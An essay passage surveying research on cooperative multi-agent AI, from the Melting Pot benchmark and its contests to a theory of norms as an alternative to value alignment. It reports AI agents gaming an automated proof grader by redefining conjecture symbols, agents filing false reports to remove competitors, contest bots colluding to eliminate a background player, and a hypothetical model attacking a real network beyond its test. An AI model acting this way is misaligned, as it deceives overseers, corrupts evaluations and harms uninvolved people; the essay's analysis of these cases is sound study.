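Sunehag and colleagues contributed their chemistry platform to the group's test suite, Melting Pot. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced Melting Pot in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* because agents tested only with their training partners may only have adapted to one another. Their example is a manufacturer of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, and needs them to cope with unfamiliar drivers in both cases.

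A test works like this:

1. Researchers choose a substrate, which is a game world and its rules without any particular co-players. They train their agents in it for as long as they like and by any method. These agents are the focal population.
2. The suite's designers have already trained a background population, which the focal agents never meet during training. The designers decide how these bots should behave, reward them for it, and check the results over 10 to 30 episodes. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, for example, one bot cleans only when others are cleaning.
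3. The two populations play together. In resident mode, focal agents are the majority. In visitor mode, they are the minority.
4. The score is the average return of the focal agents, without the background players and without any further training.
5. To make scores comparable, the researchers rescale them so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. These are usually an agent that acts at random and an "exploiter" trained directly on the test.

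Resident mode mostly tests whether a group keeps cooperating when a few strangers join, and visitor mode often tests whether newcomers can learn local customs. One visitor test uses the berry-planting game from the team's research on public sanctions. Four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve players who plant green ones. The four can't turn the majority to red, so they do better to plant green too. In another mode, copies of a single agent fill every place, which shows what would happen if everybody behaved like that agent.

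The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 tests. Leibo and colleagues tried three learning algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, each in a selfish and a prosocial variant. Selfish agents learned from their own rewards, while prosocial agents shared rewards during training, so each learned to increase the group's average.

Some agents that did well in training did badly with unfamiliar partners. In Stag Hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, prosocial A3C and OPRE agents matched the selfish ones in training, but their test scores were closer to those of random play. They had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In one of the chemistry games, OPRE agents did well in training and with unfamiliar partners but badly when copies of one agent had to fill every role. They had divided up the work in training,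 and some had learned jobs that were useful only if other agents did the rest.

Overall, prosocial training lowered scores. Sharing rewards brings back the credit assignment problem and the lazy agents that come with it. But in Clean Up, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play. Background players also earned more, on average, alongside prosocial agents. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, in which prosocial agents had failed to learn their part and so made poor partners. The main score does not reflect these effects because it excludes the background players' returns.

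*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 50 substrates and 250 tests and added roles, so that players in the same game can have different abilities or goals. A revised A3C now ranked first and OPRE last, whereas in 2021 V-MPO had ranked first, followed by OPRE and A3C. The researchers attribute the change mainly to a new component in A3C that keeps large and small rewards on a comparable scale, which V-MPO already had in 2021. The earlier ranking may therefore have reflected this component more than the algorithms' social abilities.

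Prosocial agents again scored lower overall but did best in several games, including Clean Up and, this time, Stag Hunt. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that, to succeed across the whole suite, a method would have to produce agents that balance self-interest and prosociality according to the situation.

Rescaled scores can also mislead. In the game Coins, random play loses so many points that every trained agent seems to do well by comparison, although none learned to cooperate. In one set of cooking tests, the random agent did better than all the trained agents because it kept out of the way of competent background players.

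### The two contests

Melting Pot next became the basis of a public contest at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference. According to AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, the organisers were researchers from the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind. The foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperative AI, sponsored the contest with Google DeepMind. Its *Cooperative AI Contest* page lists building consensus on how to measure cooperation as one of the contest's aims. Sunehag did not co-author the report on this contest or the one on its successor.

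In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, with a wide range of other agents. However, the contest ranked entries only by the focal agents' average return. Teams submitted agents for four games, and the organisers tested them in 51 scenarios that the teams had not been able to inspect. Of the 23 teams in the final phase, 8 beat the best earlier result.

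The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of training agents. The rules included a way to tell the team's own agents from background players and a search procedure for finding routes. The team watched how the rules performed and kept correcting them. Teams that scored highly often left the background players with low returns, and this was especially severe with handwritten rules. In a game about claiming territory, two agents from the same entry cooperated only with each other, eliminating the only background player and then dividing the land between themselves.

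Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have used several measures of welfare and scored each game separately, since the top two teams did very well in some games and badly in others. They had expected trained agents not to exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not allowed for handwritten agents.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results to find out which abilities the entries had. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it called for, such as reciprocity or following a convention. The reanalysis estimated how well each entry did when a given demand was present and when there were none. High-scoring entries stood out in the scenarios without these demands, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions.

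These estimates are rough because many of the labels applied to only a few scenarios, and Tešić and colleagues kept only seven of the sixteen, dropping duplicates and labels not associated with lower scores. Their analysis still agrees with the videos and the background players' returns, so it is hard to interpret the contest's ranking as a ranking of cooperativeness.

The follow-up contest in 2024 switched to language-model agents and to Concordia, a simulator in which agents describe in words what they want to do and a "game master" determines what happens. The foundation and Google DeepMind again sponsored it. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Every agent used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so teams competed only on the code around it,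 such as memory and instructions for reasoning.

The contest used five kinds of situation. Merchants haggled over prices, friends chose a pub, workers decided whether to strike, villages negotiated a defence against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The background players followed patterns meant to resemble human behaviour, including naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only if others do. Most tests gave agents a chance to gain by cooperating, but some included uncooperative partners to see whether the agents would adapt. In a final round, the leading agents also played one another.

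The average score of the 25 teams' agents was 0.426, where 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline that the organisers called the rational agent. When a situation called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of these requirements reduced an average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

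Gemma 2 9B was a small model even in 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Several participants also reported much higher scores during development than in the final tests. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the average may be low partly because agents were tuned too closely to the practice scenarios. The final tests also included only 14 scenarios.

### Bots as stand-ins for people

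Agapiou and colleagues hope that tests like these will let researchers consider the social consequences of an agent before anyone deploys it. The tests' value for this purpose depends on how well the background players stand in for people, which there are several reasons to doubt.

Background players are bots that don't learn. They can react within an episode, for example by cleaning only when others do, but an agent can exploit them repeatedly in the same way. People who have been cheated change their behaviour, warn others and may refuse to deal with the cheat again. A strategy that scores well against fixed bots could therefore do badly in a lasting relationship with people, and a patient, trustworthy agent may score lower than it deserves.

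The bots also reflect their designers' ideas of how people behave. Designers choose recognisable types, such as the stubborn player or the conditional cooperator, and check that each bot plays its type. This doesn't show how common the types are among people or how people mix them. The final round of the Concordia contest partly avoids this problem because the co-players came from other teams, although they all ran on the same language model.

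Low scores are more informative than high ones. An agent that can't adapt to twelve neighbours who all plant green berries probably won't cope with the less obvious customs of a human workplace. A high score shows that the agent can earn reward among certain strangers, possibly at their expense. Reporting the background players' returns next to the focal agents' would expose the worst cases. Leibo and colleagues proposed this in 2021, but the first contest ranked its entries without it two years later. Finding out whether people would accept the agent as a partner would still require a test with human players.

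## Appropriate behaviour as an alternative to aligning AI with one set of values

In the group's reinforcement learning experiments, the researchers chose the agents' rewards. In December 2024, Leibo, Sunehag and twelve co-authors published a theory of human behaviour that starts from language models and has no built-in reward. In this theory, people mostly do what is appropriate, meaning what their community considers fitting for their role and situation. Leibo, Sunehag and their co-authors use the theory to argue against the usual idea of AI alignment. Sunehag also co-authored the March 2026 version, which drops the part on governing AI and defines the part on human behaviour more precisely.

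### Five facts about norms

In the 2026 version, Leibo and colleagues list five facts that a theory of norms should explain:

- Norms depend on context. People may joke about their own family but cause offence with the same joke about a friend's.
- Their content is largely arbitrary. Mourners could just as well wear some colour other than black.
- People usually follow them automatically, for example by lowering their voices indoors.
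- They can change quickly. In one experiment, a minority with its own convention won over the whole group once it exceeded about 25 per cent.
- Communities uphold them with sanctions, which range from prison sentences to frowns and gossip.

### From context to action

The theory assumes that every adult has something like a large language model in their brain, trained on the language and habits of their culture. People choose what to do by predictive pattern completion, which means continuing a pattern from context and memory, as a language model continues text. Leibo and colleagues model a person called Alice as an actor playing Alice, who predicts what Alice would do and then does it.

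In the formal model, Alice has a pattern-completion network *p*, a memory of past events, and a workspace that holds whatever is on her mind. Each decision has four steps:

1. Alice receives an observation *o*ₜ in the form of text, which becomes the first entry in the workspace.
2. She adds further entries, *z*₁ to *z*_K, one at a time. Some are memories that resemble the current situation. Others are the network's answers to questions such as what kind of situation this is.
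3. The network completes the text with an action, *a*ₜ ~ *p*( · | φ(*o*ₜ, *z*₁, …, *z*_K)). The function φ turns the workspace into a prompt, and the ~ sign means that Alice picks the action at random, using the probabilities that the network gives.
4. She carries out the action and stores the contents of the workspace in memory.

Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana. She recalls that she is hungry and likes apples, so the most likely completion is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have the same effect, but she would recall it on many more occasions. If she saw a plate instead of the banana, she wouldn't need a memory to know not to eat it, because the network already contains that knowledge.

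None of these steps calculates a reward. Alice can still list her options, consider their consequences and choose the option with the highest expected value, but the theory treats this as one learned routine among many. Leibo and colleagues care most about the routine in which she asks what kind of situation she is in, what kind of person she is, and what such a person would do.

### Conventions, sanctions and norms

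A convention is a behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. Alice is sensitive to the convention of driving on the right if editing her memory, so that everyone she remembers driving on the right drove on the left, would make her more likely to drive on the left.

A sanction is anything said or done that conveys social approval or disapproval, and it also affects people who only hear about it. If somebody complains to a friend about the prime minister's behaviour, the friend learns what people expect of someone in that role, even though the complaint doesn't punish the prime minister. A norm exists when sanctions encourage a behaviour and the pattern of sanctioning is itself a convention among strangers, not just within a family.

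The formal definition of a sanction is too broad because it covers any information from other people that makes Alice switch from one action to another. By this test, "those apples are rotten" is a sanction against eating them, although it expresses no disapproval of anyone. The definition of a norm depends on the definition of a sanction, so the latter needs to distinguish warnings from reproaches.

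Explicit norms are rules that people can put into words, such as laws. They affect behaviour when someone recalls them. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, are stored in the network's weights, and people follow them without being able to state them exactly. An explicit norm can become implicit through repetition. This would explain why distraction interferes more with reasoning about rules than with habits, since the distraction takes up the workspace that the reasoning needs.

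The distinction also applies to AI. A system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation, gives a model explicit norms, while fine-tuning gives it implicit ones by changing its weights. Leibo and colleagues expect implicit norms to prevail when the two conflict. They also conjecture, without proof, that populations tend to keep their established norms and that newcomers adopt them.

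### Doing without rewards

The 2026 paper rejects the kind of explanation that the group's experiments on punishment relied on. It counts the work by Vinitsky, Köster and their colleagues among "rational-choice" theories, in which sanctions work by changing the payoffs. In the berry experiments by Köster, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper, a hit from the punishing beam worked because it took away points. In the new theory, such a hit signals what the community disapproves of and influences everyone who sees it.

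Leibo and colleagues accept that people respond to incentives, but they think pattern completion explains this with fewer assumptions. A reward-based theory must assume a drive to maximise something and a list of what each person values. Their theory needs only the network, which can imitate a maximiser where the context calls for one, as in an economics department. For one example of expertise without calculation, they cite a study of Hadza bow makers, who make effective hunting bows without knowing some of the design trade-offs. Many explained their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way.

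The claim to simplicity is doubtful. The network has learned from a vast amount of text in which people already follow norms and punish those who break them. This text accounts for much of the behaviour that payoffs explained in the earlier models and, like the payoffs, it comes from outside the theory. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach explains less about how culture first arose. It can explain why people punish norm-breakers when others already do, but not why anyone started punishing them.

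The theory is also hard to refute, since a suitable network could complete a pattern in almost any way. A stronger test would be to fix the network and the memories in advance, then predict how people respond to a sanction that is new to them.

### Simulation Streams

Researchers can explore the theory's consequences by simulating groups of such actors, but language models make unreliable simulators. They lose track of who has what, or state that a character has succeeded when it hasn't. *Simulation Streams* (Sunehag and Leibo, 2025) presents a programming method that limits these errors. The program stores the state of the world as a list of variables and updates them one at a time, using either a fixed formula or a line generated by the model. For example, when a character searches a grid for cheese, the model chooses each move, but formulas update the character's position and determine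 whether the cheese is there. The programmer also decides which earlier lines to include in the model's prompt at each step, so characters can have private thoughts.

In one test, three characters played catch in a park for 25 steps. If a character did something impossible, such as throwing a ball it didn't have, it got one chance to correct itself before losing a point. Over ten runs, or 250 decisions per character, Gemini 2.0 Flash made no mistakes, while Gemini 1.5 Flash made considerably more mistakes than the other models. In a simulated economy with eight markets, supply and demand cycled over 250 steps.

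These models are now old, and the test measures only whether characters follow the rules of their world. Characters can play catch without breaking any rules and still behave quite unlike people.

### The objection to a shared goal

Leibo and his co-authors object that the simplest form of alignment, between one principal and one agent, leaves out everybody else. Researchers who extend alignment to a whole society tend to assume that people share some hidden goal and disagree only because they misunderstand it or one another.

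Their main example is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under this proposal, a superintelligent AI would pursue what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be. In one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, religious fundamentalists are about to finish such an AI and consider how they would want an atheist to act in their place. Both sides eventually agree not to use the AI to impose their own morality.

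Leibo and his co-authors doubt that real moral disagreements would disappear in this way. They follow the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that people learn their own culture's morality as a whole, not as local customs added to a universal moral core, and can't easily tell which parts other cultures share. A morality that pleased everyone would have to leave out most of what people care about.

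On this view, societies hold together because they have courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, which let people accept decisions they dislike. Sunehag and his co-authors therefore want AI research to study how people who disagree can live together. They apply this even to the seemingly shared goal of preventing human extinction, because people disagree about how much to spend on it compared with, say, caring for the sick. But people can share a goal and still disagree about its priority.

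Leibo, Vezhnevets and four colleagues (2025) take the argument further in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*. Sunehag did not co-write this paper, and they say they speak for themselves, not for DeepMind. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which mathematicians can replace and still get a consistent geometry. They also largely give up the distinction between fact and opinion, arguing that communities have different norms about what counts as evidence. The 2026 paper, which Sunehag did co-write, takes a similar view of rationality.

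The criticism of Yudkowsky is partly unfair. His definition covers only what people's extrapolated wishes agree on, so it doesn't require every disagreement to disappear.

A more serious problem is that the simple form of alignment remains necessary even if humanity has no shared goal. A court can rule on what an AI system may do, but the ruling is useless if nobody can make the system comply. A community that customises a system needs a reliable way to make the system follow the community's chosen norms, and much alignment research is about this. Leibo and colleagues partly accept the point in their 2025 paper. They assume that developers will do their best at technical alignment, and ask how to keep the remaining failures from destabilising society.

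Sunehag and his colleagues take a similar approach to AI systems that seek power. They see the main danger in any person, group or machine gaining overwhelming power, and would rather strengthen institutions than focus on removing each agent's desire for power. This works only if the institutions can detect and stop an agent that seeks power, which becomes harder as agents become more capable.

### Different systems for different communities

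General-purpose chatbots know little about whom they are talking to, so their developers make them sound like a corporate helpline. Leibo and his co-authors propose many specialised systems instead. One company would provide a base model with fundamental safety and legal safeguards, and developers and communities would adapt copies of it. An assistant for comedy writers could then swear even if one for kindergarten teachers could not. Researchers working on "pluralistic alignment" also take disagreement seriously, but they mostly try to make a single system represent many views.

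Communities would teach their systems through sanctions. In one-way sanctioning, a system learns from people's reactions to it and to one another, including records of what got users banned from a forum. Users can abuse this, as in 2016, when a group taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make offensive remarks. The proposed safeguards are to check how trustworthy users are and to delay new norms until they have passed safety tests. Checking trustworthiness could be difficult, since the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments filed false reports to remove their competitors. The 2025 paper calls for feedback mechanisms that grow stronger under attack, but this is more a goal than a method.

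In two-way sanctioning, the system also sanctions people. Chatbots already do this when they refuse a request or lecture the user. Some of this may be useful, because a companion chatbot that never objects could teach its user that extremist jokes are acceptable. But a government could also order all chatbots to scold impolite users, which the paper calls "relatively dystopian" for a liberal democracy.

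A system that learns a community's norms will learn the unjust ones too. Sunehag and his co-authors acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that women in their own culture do more than their share of unrewarding tasks at work. An assistant that learned from the sanctions in such a workplace would probably assign those tasks to women. People can also break a norm in order to weaken it, as Rosa Parks did when she refused to give up her seat, but an assistant designed to fit in might have advised her against it.

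The base model's safeguards could rule out the worst practices, but someone would have to decide which practices those are for all communities. The authors give the example of an extremist network that tells its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They think it is very hard to say when the provider should intervene, and they offer no general rule.

In 2025, Leibo and colleagues argued that rejecting universal values doesn't mean "anything goes". Societies can condemn war crimes, for example, because rules against them protect coexistence, without claiming that those rules are timeless truths. This justification may be enough for writing laws, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks slavery was wrong even where it kept the peace.

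Systems from different communities will also have to deal with one another, and they may disagree about what is fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this with a game in which two players must choose the same option:

| Both choose | First player gets | Second player gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| S | 2 | 2 | 4 |

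Both players get nothing if they choose differently. A player who wants the highest total favours B, while one who wants to help the worse-off player favours S. Both principles are impartial, so two reasonable players could each insist on their own choice and get nothing.

The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate, the agents cooperated with partners they had not trained with. In the game above and in a grid world with a similar conflict, agents did much worse when their partner had learned a different principle of fairness. In the grid world, some agents mistook a partner's different principle for cheating and punished the partner.

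Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of acceptable principles and let them switch when a partner seemed to follow a different one. In the simple game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no principle in common. This supports the view that agents can get along without agreeing on everything, but still need some common ground. But an agent that accepted either principle ended up following whichever one an inflexible partner followed, so communities might gain by making their systems inflexible unless some institution sets the terms. The experiments also assumed that the agents knew each other's rewards, which real negotiators often don't.

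### Indifference to side effects

The 2024 argument against alignment also rests on a claim about how language models fail. Earlier safety researchers worried that a cleaning robot trained by reinforcement learning would throw away a mobile phone along with the sweet wrappers. Leibo and his co-authors replied that a language model can already distinguish rubbish from valuables, and that users can simply tell it to act like a human janitor. They wrote that such systems fail by losing track of the role they are meant to play rather than by disregarding side effects.

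This reply shows that a model has learned what matters to people, but not that it will act on what it has learned. For example, a model assigned to break into a simulated network as a security test could attack a real company instead because a configuration error has connected it to the internet.

The theory of appropriateness could explain part of the harm as a misjudgement of context. Attacking a simulated network is appropriate, and the model would have mistaken a real network for a simulated one. But if it saw signs that the network was real and carried on, its failure would look much like the indifference that the earlier researchers feared. The behaviour would be inappropriate, but calling it that wouldn't help a developer prevent it.

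The paper describes the most powerful systems as products of imitating human language rather than of reinforcement learning, but training methods have changed since it appeared. Only three months before the paper, OpenAI had released o1, which it trained to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. Developers now use such training heavily. This training rewards models for completing tasks, so the old worry about agents that neglect everything except their task is relevant again.

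### Norms among machines

Leibo and his co-authors expect machines to develop norms of their own. If machines copy human norms imperfectly and some versions spread better than others, the norms will evolve. Machines might sanction one another by restricting access to data, computing power or networks. The authors warn that such norms could drift away from human values if people cannot sanction the machines. They still think a society of people and machines together is more likely than a separate machine society.

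*DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 2026 DeepMind study that offers some early evidence. Researchers asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. The agents could exchange messages, and every proof that passed an automatic grader went into a shared library. They had solved 37 problems honestly when one agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture to make it trivially true. The trick spread through the library in 27 minutes. Fourteen per cent of the agents cheated, while about a quarter audited the work of others, boycotted or filed complaints.

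The spread of the trick fits the theory's account of conventions, since the library contained successful precedents and some agents followed them instead of the written rule. But it fits a reward-based account equally well, because copying the trick was an easy way to pass the grader.

The complaints are sanctions in the theory's sense, but they are weak evidence that machines develop norms of their own. The researchers imposed the ban on cheating, and all the agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had learned about cheating from human text. A better test would draw on the theory's conjecture about newcomers. Researchers could add new agents to one group that sanctions cheating and to another that tolerates it, give both the same instructions, and see whether the newcomers adopt their group's norm.
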